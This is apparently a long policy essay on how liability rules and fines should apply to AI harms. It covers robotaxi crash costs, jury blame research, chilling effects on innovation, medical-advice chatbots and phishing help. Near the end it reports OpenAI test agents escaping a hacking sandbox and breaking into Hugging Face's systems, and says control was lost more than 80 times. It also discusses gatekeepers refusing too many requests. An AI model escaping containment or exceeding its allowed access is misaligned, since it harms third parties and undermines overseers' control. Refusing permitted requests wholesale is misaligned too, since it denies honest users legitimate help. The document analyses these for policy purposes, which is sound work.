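In an invented example, human drivers and an AI fleet cover the same number of miles in the same city. The humans have 100 crashes, of which 60 are their fault, and the AI has 20. Each crash does £100,000 of damage. The humans' crashes do £10 million of damage in total, but the humans pay £6 million because they pay only for the crashes that were their fault. Under strict liability, the AI company pays £2 million for all 20 of its crashes. It pays more per crash than the humans, £100,000 against an average of £60,000, but only a third as much for the same mileage.

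The result depends heavily on the rule. The table assumes that a reasonable driver would have avoided three of the AI's 20 crashes and that one crash was due to a malfunction. Three in 20 is roughly the share in Teoh and colleagues' study if the doubtful cases are included.

| Rule for the AI company | Cost to the company | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as Abbott proposes | £0.3m | Victims of the three avoidable crashes |
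| Responsibility without fault, as Abraham and Rabin propose | £2m | All the victims |
| Fleet performance, as Geistfeld proposes | £0.1m | Victims of the malfunction |
| Payment to the state, as Shavell proposes | £2m, including the company's own losses | The state |
| Strict liability with damages multiplied by five | £10m | All the victims |

These numbers illustrate Abbott's complaint about strict liability. Replacing the human drivers with the AI prevents £8 million of harm but cuts payments by only £4 million. If the AI cost £5 million more to run, society would gain £3 million from the change, but whoever paid the bills would be £1 million worse off. Applying negligence to both would make the AI cheaper, because payments would fall by £5.7 million. Applying strict liability to both would also make it cheaper, because the human drivers would then pay £10 million and replacing them with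 the AI would save the full £8 million. The problem is therefore the difference between the two rules, and lawmakers could remove it by holding human drivers to strict liability too.

If its damages were multiplied by five, the company would pay £10 million, £4 million more than the human drivers, even though its cars had 80 fewer crashes. Any multiplier above three would make the company pay more than the humans.

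A multiplier of five is right under the harm-over-probability rule if the company escapes payment for four crashes in every five. That is very unlikely for a robotaxi, because the car records the crash, the company has to report it to the federal regulator if anyone is hurt, and the victim can usually read the company's name on the door. If the company paid for 90% of its crashes, each payment should be about £111,000, and the total would still be £2 million. Human drivers escape payment more often. According to the federal estimates that Waymo uses, police are not told about 60% of American crashes that only damage property, or about 32% of those that injure people. Drivers settle some of these privately, but on detection alone the case for multiplying damages is stronger for human drivers than for robotaxi companies.

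Detecting a crash is easier than establishing who caused it, because companies write the federal reports themselves. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the companies' written accounts. In 26 of the crashes, the points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. If liability depended on fault, investigators would need the sensor recordings as well as the company's account. One of the main practical advantages of strict liability is that it avoids much of this work.

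### Do people blame machines more?

Public anger may push penalties away from any of these rules. In the best-known experiment on the subject, published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary cases in which a car with two drivers sharing control killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient with faults in cars that share control with a driver. The jury that gave Tesla a third of the blame for the Florida crash fits this pattern, although its punitive award was not lenient.

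People seem to respond differently when the machine drives alone. In a 2021 study by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, participants blamed both human drivers and automated cars less when the driving situation was harder, but they consistently blamed the automated cars more than the human drivers. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues published experiments on crashes in which one vehicle was not at fault. When that vehicle was automated, participants paid more attention to it and thought more about how it could have avoided the crash. They then held its maker more liable than they would a human driver in the same position.

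The findings are compatible, since people appear to blame a machine less if there is a careless person beside it and more if there is nobody else in the car to blame. However, the participants read short descriptions and had nothing at stake, whereas jurors hear evidence for days and see the victim's family. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) concluded in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that makers of automated vehicles were right to worry about how juries would treat them. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American road safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect the machines "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the human record.

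There are reasons to let this blame affect penalties. Cooter argued that punishment expresses a community's anger, and a regulator that ignored the anger could lose the public's trust. People may also be responding to a real difference between machines and people. When a motorist fails to notice a pedestrian, we learn about one motorist, but when a self-driving car does, thousands of others with the same software might do so too.

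A heavier fine is a poor response to either concern. If every car may have the same fault, the regulator can order a repair or take the fleet off the road, and it would do so whether or not people were angry. The company will also be penalized each time the fault causes harm. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people were angry at companies whose cars had done nothing wrong. Heavier fines would cost those companies money without giving their engineers a fault to correct.

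Blame is a better guide to penalties when it follows a decision somebody made. If managers know their cars fail to notice roadworks but keep the cars on the freeway to protect revenue, people will be angry for the same reason they are angry with a motorist who knowingly drives with faulty brakes. The law punishes that motorist more severely than one whose brakes fail without warning, and it could treat the company the same way.

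## Do heavier penalties keep useful AI off the market?

A company whose self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers still has to pay for the crashes they have, but it isn't paid for the crashes they prevent. This can delay a safer product even when every penalty is the right size, and heavier penalties can lengthen the delay. Economists have measured the effect mainly in other industries, especially medical devices, where lawsuits have delayed new products and made some of them safer.

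### The benefits a company isn't paid for

Damages equal to the harm give a company a reason to make safer products, as Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* But a safer product also benefits people who pay the company nothing.

In the earlier city, human drivers have 100 crashes a year and an AI fleet would have 20 over the same mileage, each doing £100,000 of damage. If the humans drive taxis, and the AI company could earn £1.5 million in its first year after running costs, it would owe £2 million under strict liability and lose £0.5 million by launching now. If it expects better software to halve its crashes by next year, it will do better to wait. Waiting saves the company £0.5 million, but during that year the human drivers have 80 more crashes than the fleet would have had, which do £8 million of damage.

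The £2 million penalty is correct because it equals the harm. Part of the problem is the mismatch Abbott described. The AI company has to match the fares of taxi drivers, who pay only for crashes that are their fault. If taxi drivers had to pay for every crash, their fares would rise, and the AI company could probably charge enough to launch at once.

Even then, some people would benefit without paying. Waymo estimates that over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than average drivers would have had. Nobody knows which pedestrians would have been hurt, so Waymo can't charge them.

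Competition, however, pushes companies to release sooner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, and many of the people an AI system harms are not its customers. If the first robotaxi company in a city could expect to keep most of the passengers, it might accept the £0.5 million loss or launch before it had finished testing. A 2013 article by Florian Baumann and Klaus Heine argued that punitive damages could correct this haste. A penalty that delays a company with thin profits and no rivals may therefore be about right for a company racing its competitors.

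### When nobody knows where the line is

Vague rules can make companies too cautious even if courts are right on average. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, analyses companies that must choose how much risk to take before they know how much a court will allow. As in Craswell's example of the toxic leak, taking more care also improves a company's chance of paying nothing, so it may take more care than the harm justifies.

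In their notation, x is the risk the company runs, x* is the best level of risk for society, L(x) is the expected harm, and F(x) is the chance that a court finds the company liable. F′ and L′ are the rates at which F and L rise with risk. A company that pays for all its harm when it loses in court will be too careful if F′(x*) × L(x*) is greater than [1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*), and not careful enough if it is smaller. The first expression is what the company gains by making a loss in court less likely. The second is the part of any reduction in harm that saves the company nothing, because it might have escaped liability anyway.

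Suppose 20 crashes a year is the best level for the AI fleet, because preventing one more would cost slightly more than the £100,000 it would save. A court will make the company pay for all its crashes if it decides there were too many, and for none otherwise. The table shows what the company would save by cutting its crashes from 20 to 19.

| What the company expects of the court | Chance of liability at 20 crashes | Chance at 19 | Saving from preventing one crash |
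|---|---|---|---|
| A limit somewhere between 15 and 25 | 50% | 40% | £240,000 |
| A limit somewhere between 0 and 40 | 50% | 47.5% | £97,500 |
| A limit somewhere between 0 and 100 | 20% | 19% | £39,000 |

In the first row, the company would spend up to £240,000 to prevent £100,000 of damage, and it might postpone its launch to do so. In the last row, the rule is so vague and probably so lenient that the company would spend too little. Moderate doubt about the law therefore tends to make companies too cautious, and extreme doubt tends to make them careless. Calfee and Craswell add that companies that dislike risk will be more cautious still.

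Raising the penalty to make up for the chance that the company escapes it makes the first case worse. The company is liable only half the time, so the h/p formula would double the damages, and the company would then spend up to £480,000 to prevent one crash. Calfee and Craswell's formula gives 0.4 as the right multiplier.

Courts could instead charge only for crashes above the limit, so a company just over the limit would owe very little. In the first row, preventing one crash would then save the company about £45,000, which is too little. Doubling those smaller damages would bring the saving close to £100,000. Strict liability is simpler, because there is no limit to guess and each crash prevented saves the company exactly £100,000.

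Some British rules for self-driving cars are clear, such as the one on red lights. But a company can't know in advance exactly what a regulator will consider careless driving, and the draft safety principles don't set a target crash rate. The regulator could keep this uncertainty from making companies too cautious by starting with very small fines for driving only slightly below the standard.

### How lawsuits affected new products

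The evidence on whether product liability discourages innovation is mixed. The American economist Michael Porter wrote in 1990 that liability in the United States was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers with different liability costs and estimated that those costs raised the average firm's research spending, relative to its size, by 15%. The effect turned negative only at very high liability costs. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were trying to avoid lawsuits over defective designs. But the study compared firms in a single period, so inventive firms may instead have made riskier products and paid more for insurance as a result.

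Medical implants are the clearest example of liability holding back a whole industry. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, the much richer company that had supplied the polymer. In response, other suppliers began withdrawing materials for implants of all kinds from sale.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect using American patents on medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They compared implants, excluding the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits, with devices that stay outside the body. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Patients' loss of confidence in implants can't explain all of the drop, because American firms' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which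 could buy materials elsewhere more easily. Approvals of new implants fell as well.

DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer, because implants were a small part of its market. The company could give them up and lose little, but patients went without devices that were never developed. Galasso and Luo estimate that loss at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from fewer faulty implants. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered over the next four to five years.

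The same economists found a milder effect when patients sued the makers of the devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the affected category. The drop among rivals in that category was about half as large. But the firms kept patenting, their other products were unaffected, and applications recovered after the lawsuit ended.

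The devices that did appear seem to have been safer. Products introduced during a lawsuit had fewer reports of deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and products introduced afterwards had fewer still. Firms were also more likely to patent safety improvements while the lawsuit lasted. Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so lower sales might explain some of the fall in reported injuries. They also mention that lawsuits can delay repairs, because lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a case. The victims may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective.

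### What this means for AI

Galasso and Luo suggest that what happened with implants could happen with AI and robotics, because a large supplier may abandon a market where harm is hard to predict and its customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. A company that sells a general AI model to thousands of businesses could be in DuPont's position. It might refuse to sell to a small medical firm that brought in little revenue but could expose it to a very large lawsuit.

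In an economic model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a supplier held liable for accidents at the firms that use its system can raise its fees to cover the cost, and everybody's profits and spending on safety stay the same. This works when the supplier can estimate the cost, as the model assumes. After Vitek's collapse, suppliers of implant materials could not estimate theirs, and they left the market.

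Robotaxis differ from the implant case because Waymo both designs the driving system and runs the service, so it can't escape liability by giving up a minor customer. It can also estimate its costs, since its published figures show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 180 over 271.3 million miles, which is enough for an insurer to predict next year's claims reasonably well. A supplier of cameras or maps for self-driving cars is more likely to behave like DuPont, especially if the robotaxi company is a start-up and only the supplier can afford to pay the victims.

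### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay comes from the American research organisation RAND. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing self-driving cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example of each policy. If Americans could buy the cars from 2020, 1.1 million lives would be saved by 2070. If regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were about 90% safer, 580,000 would be saved. Waiting would therefore lead to about 520,000 more deaths.

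The result depends on when the cars arrive, how quickly people buy them and how quickly they improve. Kalra and Groves ran 500 versions with different assumptions, and in every one, releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run. They assumed the cars would improve mainly by driving more miles. In the early-release example, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035 because so many people are using them. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company, and said he had no influence on the report.

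Deployment has since been much slower than in the early-release example, but the cars have become safer much sooner. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in one year. Yet Waymo reports that on city streets its cars already have 95% fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone than average drivers do (0.01 per million miles, against 0.21). Waymo reached this level with a few thousand cars, whereas RAND's model linked such gains to use by millions of people. These figures come from one company, so they don't show that every developer could do the same.

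This weakens the case for releasing cars that are only slightly better than human drivers, since a company can apparently make them much safer first, but it strengthens the case against delaying cars that are already much safer. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, or roughly 370 for every 1% of the country's driving. If self-driving cars took over 1% of the driving and prevented 10% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 37 more deaths. If they prevented 80%, it would lead to about 300.

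Kalra recognised that a serious crash could turn the public against the whole industry, and thought the best time to release the cars was probably somewhere between the two examples. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the damage to the industry fell mostly on Cruise, while Waymo went on to expand. But people may still expect robotaxis to be safer than the average driver. The researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

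RAND studied when regulators should allow self-driving cars, so its figures apply to penalties only if penalties make companies delay releasing them. The largest withdrawals of robotaxis so far, including Waymo's from freeways in November 2026, have followed orders from regulators and known safety faults. Without a comparison of Waymo and human drivers on freeways, nobody can tell whether that pause has saved lives or led to more deaths.

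### Claims and evidence about AI companies

Business groups often warn that liability will hold AI back. According to Galasso and Luo's 2024 paper, this was the main objection from European business when the European Union began to revise its product liability rules. These warnings are useful because companies know their own plans, but companies would also save money under weaker rules, and they lose nothing if they say a law will stop them launching and then launch anyway.

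People who dispute these warnings also rely mostly on argument. *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a legal test for judging the behaviour of AI systems, argues that predictable standards of reasonable conduct would make innovation less risky for companies acting in good faith. This fits Calfee and Craswell's analysis, but nobody has yet tried the test in a market.

US law on AI products is uncertain. Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a guide for companies being sued, describes lawsuits that treat chatbots as defective consumer products. Courts have not settled how far free-speech protections, or a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, apply to these cases. A developer deciding whether to release a cautious medical chatbot therefore has little legal guidance.

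The closure of Yara AI, a start-up offering a therapy chatbot trained by mental health experts, shows how hard it is to recognise a chilling effect. Fortune (2025) reported that the founders, citing safety concerns, closed the company in November 2025, withdrew the free product and cancelled a planned subscription service. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes co-founder Joe Braidwood as writing that for people in crisis, AI was "Not just inadequate. Dangerous".

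Braidwood gave danger to users as the reason for the closure, so it is weak evidence about liability. If he was right, users were better off without the product, and a penalty that led to the same result would have worked as intended. If the chatbot mostly helped people with everyday stress who couldn't find a therapist, its closure was a loss, whatever caused it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting withdrawn products. They would need to know what the chatbot's users did instead and how they fared, much as the crash studies compare Waymo with the drivers it replaces.

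### What each remedy costs in deterrence

Lawmakers can reduce the risk of a chilling effect in several ways, but some of them also remove an AI company's reason to make its product safer. For the company that would lose £0.5 million by launching now, the table shows the profit or loss from an immediate launch under each option, and what the company would save by preventing one more crash that would do £100,000 of damage.

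| Remedy | Result of launching now | Saving from preventing one more crash |
|---|---|---|
| None (full damages) | £0.5m loss | £100,000 |
| Cap of £1m on what it pays | £0.5m profit | Nothing until it has fewer than 10 crashes |
| No liability if it follows approved practice | £1.5m profit | Nothing |
| Half damages in the first year | £0.5m profit | £50,000 |
| Compensation fund with a fixed £2m levy | £0.5m loss | Nothing |
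| Full damages and a fixed payment of £0.6m | £0.1m profit | £100,000 |

A cap removes deterrence where the harm is greatest, but it protects a company from an unpredictable, ruinous award, which may matter more to investors than the average cost. The cap should be well above the harm the company expects to cause, or it will reduce what careless companies pay. Britain's proposed caps apply to fines but not to compensation, which limits the loss of deterrence.

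A 2008 US Supreme Court decision provided a test of safe harbours, which protect companies that follow an approved practice. The court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients generally could not use state law to challenge the design of devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over those devices fell relative to lawsuits over risky devices that had passed a simpler review. Lawsuits over the fully reviewed devices were also no longer linked to fewer new products. The protection seems to have worked, but patients injured by a bad design that the regulator had missed lost the chance of compensation.

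The risk would be greater for a self-driving car, because its software can change many times after a regulator approves it. A safe harbour would be less risky if it protected companies only from extra penalties, such as punitive damages, and not from having to compensate victims. It should also end when the company learns of a fault.

Lower penalties in the early years help a new product reach the market, and they are easy to explain. But they also weaken the company's reason to prevent crashes when engineers have the most faults to find. In the example, the company would ignore a £70,000 repair that prevented a crash. People would also argue about when the early period ended, since a company could present each new software version as a new product.

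No-fault compensation funds, like Abraham and Rabin's scheme, pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States has compensated people injured by childhood vaccines this way since 1988, using a tax on each dose. A fund makes costs more predictable but doesn't reduce them, so the AI company would still lose £0.5 million by launching. With a fixed levy, it would also pay the same whether it had 10 crashes or 30. The fund could restore the incentive to prevent crashes by basing each company's levy on its own crashes, as insurers do, but it would then have to decide which company caused each crash.

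A subsidy is the only remedy in the table that makes the launch profitable and keeps the company's full incentive to prevent crashes. The government would spend £0.6 million to avoid £8 million of crash damage. Calfee and Craswell described a similar rule, under which a company pays for harm above a benchmark and receives money if it causes less. With a benchmark of 15 crashes, a company with 20 would pay £0.5 million and one with 10 would receive £0.5 million. Wherever the benchmark is set, preventing a crash is worth £100,000 to the company, so doubts about the benchmark don't distort its choices. They objected that every company would have to go to court to pay or be paid, but robotaxi companies already report their crashes to regulators.

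The government can't easily know that a subsidy of £0.6 million is enough, and a company would have an incentive to ask for £3 million. Payments based on crash rates could attract companies to quiet suburbs where crashes are rare, unless officials adjusted the benchmark for each area. Taxpayers might also object to paying a company whose car had just killed somebody. Charging human drivers for more of the harm they do would avoid the need for a subsidy, but few politicians would want to propose it.

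### Whether small developers need different rules

Small developers have the most plausible complaint about heavy penalties, because a fine that barely affects Waymo could close a start-up. But a small company can't lose more than its assets, however much harm it causes. Suppose a start-up with £300,000 in assets runs ten self-driving cars, which together have a 1% chance each year of causing a fatal crash that would do £2 million of harm to other people. A £5,000 improvement would halve that risk and prevent £10,000 of expected harm, but it would save the start-up only £1,500, so the company won't make it. The start-up is judgment-proof for most of the harm, and a lower penalty would make it even less careful.

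The Vitek case shows that when a small manufacturer can't compensate its victims, they may sue the richest company connected with the product, and suppliers may then refuse to deal with other small manufacturers, including careful ones. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting fell among firms of all sizes, so a lenient rule for small firms would not have protected them from losing suppliers.

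Compulsory insurance deals with both problems better than a lower penalty does. If the start-up had to insure against the full £2 million, and the insurer checked its safety measures, the improvement could cut its premium by about £10,000 and would be worth making. The insurer would pay victims, who would then have less reason to sue the camera supplier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI systems, argues that insurers being very effective at reducing a kind of harm is a reason to make developers more liable for it. These benefits depend on insurers being able to judge the risk, which is easier for cars than for a new kind of product with no record of claims.

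Small companies have a better case for help with costs that don't depend on the harm they do. A report on one crash, a legal opinion on a vague rule or an application for approval may cost a ten-car company almost as much as it costs a 4,000-car company. Regulators could give small developers free advice, standard forms and quick answers on whether a planned service meets the rules, without reducing the penalties for injuring somebody.

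## How far do these lessons apply to AI that does not drive?

Several features of driving make penalties easier to set. Insurers can set premiums for a robotaxi because they can count its crashes. Traffic law has a detailed rule for nearly every manoeuvre, and for each one a court can ask what a competent driver would have done. The car records how it drove. One crash rarely hurts more than a few people. A company also needs permission to run a driverless service, and a regulator can withdraw it within days.

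Few other uses of AI have all these features. The table compares driving with three other cases: a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice, a model that helps a user commit a crime, and an agent (an AI system that takes actions itself to carry out tasks) that breaks into someone's computers.

| | Driving | Medical advice | Help with a crime | Computer break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Detailed | A general duty of care | Clear, but they depend on intent | Clear, but they depend on intent |
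| Human comparator | Competent driver | Doctor or neighbour | Accomplice or shopkeeper | Hacker |
| Record | Sensor data | The chat, but not what the user did next | The chat, but rarely the crime | Activity logs, if anyone reads them |
| Harm from one event | Usually a few people | Usually one user | Depends on the crime | From one website to thousands of companies |
| Permission to withdraw | Yes | Rarely | Rarely, and useless once people can download the model | None for private testing |

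### Medical advice

Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot whether he needs an ambulance. The reply is that he probably has indigestion and should rest, and he dies at home that night.

If a doctor had given him that advice, his family could claim compensation for negligence, and the medical regulator could end the doctor's career. In England, an exceptionally bad mistake that kills a patient can amount to gross negligence manslaughter, which carries up to life imprisonment. If a neighbour had given the same advice, there would probably be no penalty, because Britain lets almost anyone offer a medical opinion as long as they don't pretend to be a doctor. California is stricter, and practising medicine there without a licence can carry up to three years in custody.

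The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the court compares the chatbot with a doctor or a neighbour. A company that advertises its chatbot as a source of health advice has little ground to object if the court chooses the doctor. The court could show the conversation to several doctors and ask whether a competent one, with only those typed words to go on, would have sent the man to hospital. This resembles the test for careless driving, though doctors disagree more often than motorists disagree about red lights.

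Either the developer or an operator, such as a pharmacy chain that puts the chatbot in its app, might be held responsible for the chatbot. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Government lawyers have mostly pursued the developer. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over harms that included dangerous medical advice and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

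Florida also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks. If Florida can prove that, this is the kind of case where a personal penalty makes most sense, because people decide what to conceal.

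Harm from a chatbot's advice is much harder to detect than harm on the road. The company has the conversation but doesn't know that the man died, and his family may not know that he asked a chatbot. Suppose 20 people a year die after following such advice, each death counts as £2 million of harm, and families trace one in ten of the deaths to the chatbot. The h/p formula would make each award £20 million. But if the chatbot also sent 200 people to hospital in time, the company would pay £40 million a year for the deaths, with no credit for the people it helped. It might stop answering health questions, which would leave those 200 worse off. Judging each reply by what a competent doctor would have written reduces this problem, because the company would pay only for the bad replies.

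### Help with a crime

Suppose a user asks an AI model for an email that looks as if it came from a bank, sends it to a pensioner and steals £20,000. A person who wrote that email knowing what it was for would be an accomplice. English law punishes accomplices like the main offender, so the writer could face up to ten years in prison, the maximum for fraud. But if the writer believed the email was for teaching office staff to recognise scams, they would have committed no offence.

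Thousands of people may ask a model for the same phishing email, and many of them really do train office staff. Nobody at the company reads the requests, so nobody there has an accomplice's guilty mind. A shopkeeper may be a closer comparison. In England, a shop commits an offence if it sells a kitchen knife to someone under 18, even if the buyer only wants it for cooking, but it has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. Under a similar rule for AI, a court would consider what checks the company made before its model helped.

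A large difference from driverless cars is that the user can still be punished. In 1986 the law professor Reinier Kraakman described when the law should also penalise a third party that can prevent a wrong by refusing to cooperate, which he called a "gatekeeper". He argued that this makes sense when penalties on the wrongdoer don't work well enough. Online fraud meets that condition, because the thief may be abroad, unknown or broke.

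Gatekeepers have a reason to refuse too many requests, though. Suppose one request in 50 comes from a fraudster and leads to £1,000 of harm, while each of the other 49 is worth £30 to an honest user. Refusing all 50 would prevent £1,000 of harm but cost honest users £1,470, so society is better off if the model helps with all of them. But if the company earns a few pence per request and has to pay the £1,000, it will refuse everybody. It should pay only if it omitted a check worth making, such as asking for a verified business account.

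When anyone can download and run a model, a penalty can only influence the developer's decision to release it. Nobody can recall the copies from private computers the way a regulator can order Waymo's whole fleet off the road.

### Breaking into a computer

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said the agents were looking for answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own work.

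A person who did this could go to prison under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A first offender can face up to five years for breaking into a computer to take information, if the motive was financial or the information was worth more than $5,000, and up to ten years for deliberately causing damage. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would eventually lead to "an indictment or sanctions".

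These crimes require someone to intend the unauthorised access. The best-known human precedent is similar to OpenAI's case. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that he meant to spread quietly between computers, but it copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed many of them. Prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack only the computers inside the test, so they would probably not be convicted even under that precedent.

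OpenAI may be more fairly compared to a zoo whose tiger escapes than to a hacker. The keeper of a dangerous wild animal usually has to pay for the harm it does, however good the fence was, because the keeper, not the neighbours, chose to have the animal. On this view, OpenAI should compensate Hugging Face even if nobody proves it was careless, and prison should be reserved for people who ignored a known flaw in the safeguards or lied about it.

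### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The case is civil, so nobody risks prison. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

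One claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state challenge OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models under strict control. The other is public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole. Both are much broader than a traffic rule. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the Unfair Competition Law as deliberately sweeping, so that it can cover new kinds of misconduct as well as familiar ones. This breadth helps a state whose legislature has not yet written a rule on containing AI agents, but it left OpenAI without a clear rule to follow. By Calfee and Craswell's reasoning, other developers may now be too cautious or too careless, depending on how widely they think judgments could vary.

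California wants an order to end the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits from risky practices, and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which would come to about $200,000. Counting the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the attack would bring the penalty to $1.75 million, and counting their approximately 17,600 actions would bring it to $44 million. If the court counted a million Californians who had relied on a misleading promise, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. California courts have counted this way before, when they ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million over its pelvic mesh implants after counting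 misleading communications individually.

The request for profits raises a similar difficulty. A model still under test has earned nothing, so the clearest gain is the money OpenAI saved by not building a stronger test environment. If OpenAI saved $20 million and a court estimated the savings at $18 million, the company would still be ahead, which is the problem Polinsky and Shavell warned about.

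The order to change its practices could matter more than the money, as a compliance notice does in Britain. But California had no permit to suspend. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways six days after its cars entered a closed one. The attorney general went to court four months after the break-in and still has to persuade a judge.

OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point has some merit. In July, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures. If the companies that disclose failures are the ones that get sued, their rivals have a reason not to look for their own, which is the problem Arlen identified in 1994.

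California responds that OpenAI has not been open enough. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, and withheld details of other incidents. The court could take both arguments into account by setting a modest penalty for the incidents OpenAI reported and a much higher one for anything it hid.

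### What the new AI laws punish

California had an AI safety law when the agents escaped. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But KQED found that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

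The first public accusation under Senate Bill 53 also concerned a company's own promises. Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments by releasing a coding model, and that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The law would punish a developer that ignored a demanding plan but not one that followed a weak plan.

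From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will similarly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but amendments agreed with the governor cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

The European Union's AI Act allows far larger fines. *Article 101* caps fines for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Other parts of the Act set caps of 7% or €35 million for banned practices, such as manipulating vulnerable people, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect information. For small firms, the cap is the lower of the two figures.

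The table compares these limits with two companies' revenue in 2025, about $13 billion for OpenAI and about $400 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet.

| Law and breach | Maximum | For OpenAI | For Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, banned practices | 7% of turnover | $910m | $28bn |
| EU, general-purpose model rules | 3% of turnover | $390m | $12bn |
| EU, incorrect information to authorities | 1% of turnover | $130m | $4bn |
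| New York, repeat violation | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| California, each violation | $1m | $1m | $1m |

OpenAI took in $1 million, the maximum fine in California, about every 40 minutes in 2025, and Alphabet did so in less than a minute and a half. For someone earning £35,000, a fine equal to the same share of income would be £2.70. A fine's size relative to revenue suggests how much attention a finance department will give it, though revenue is the wrong measure of what the fine ought to be.

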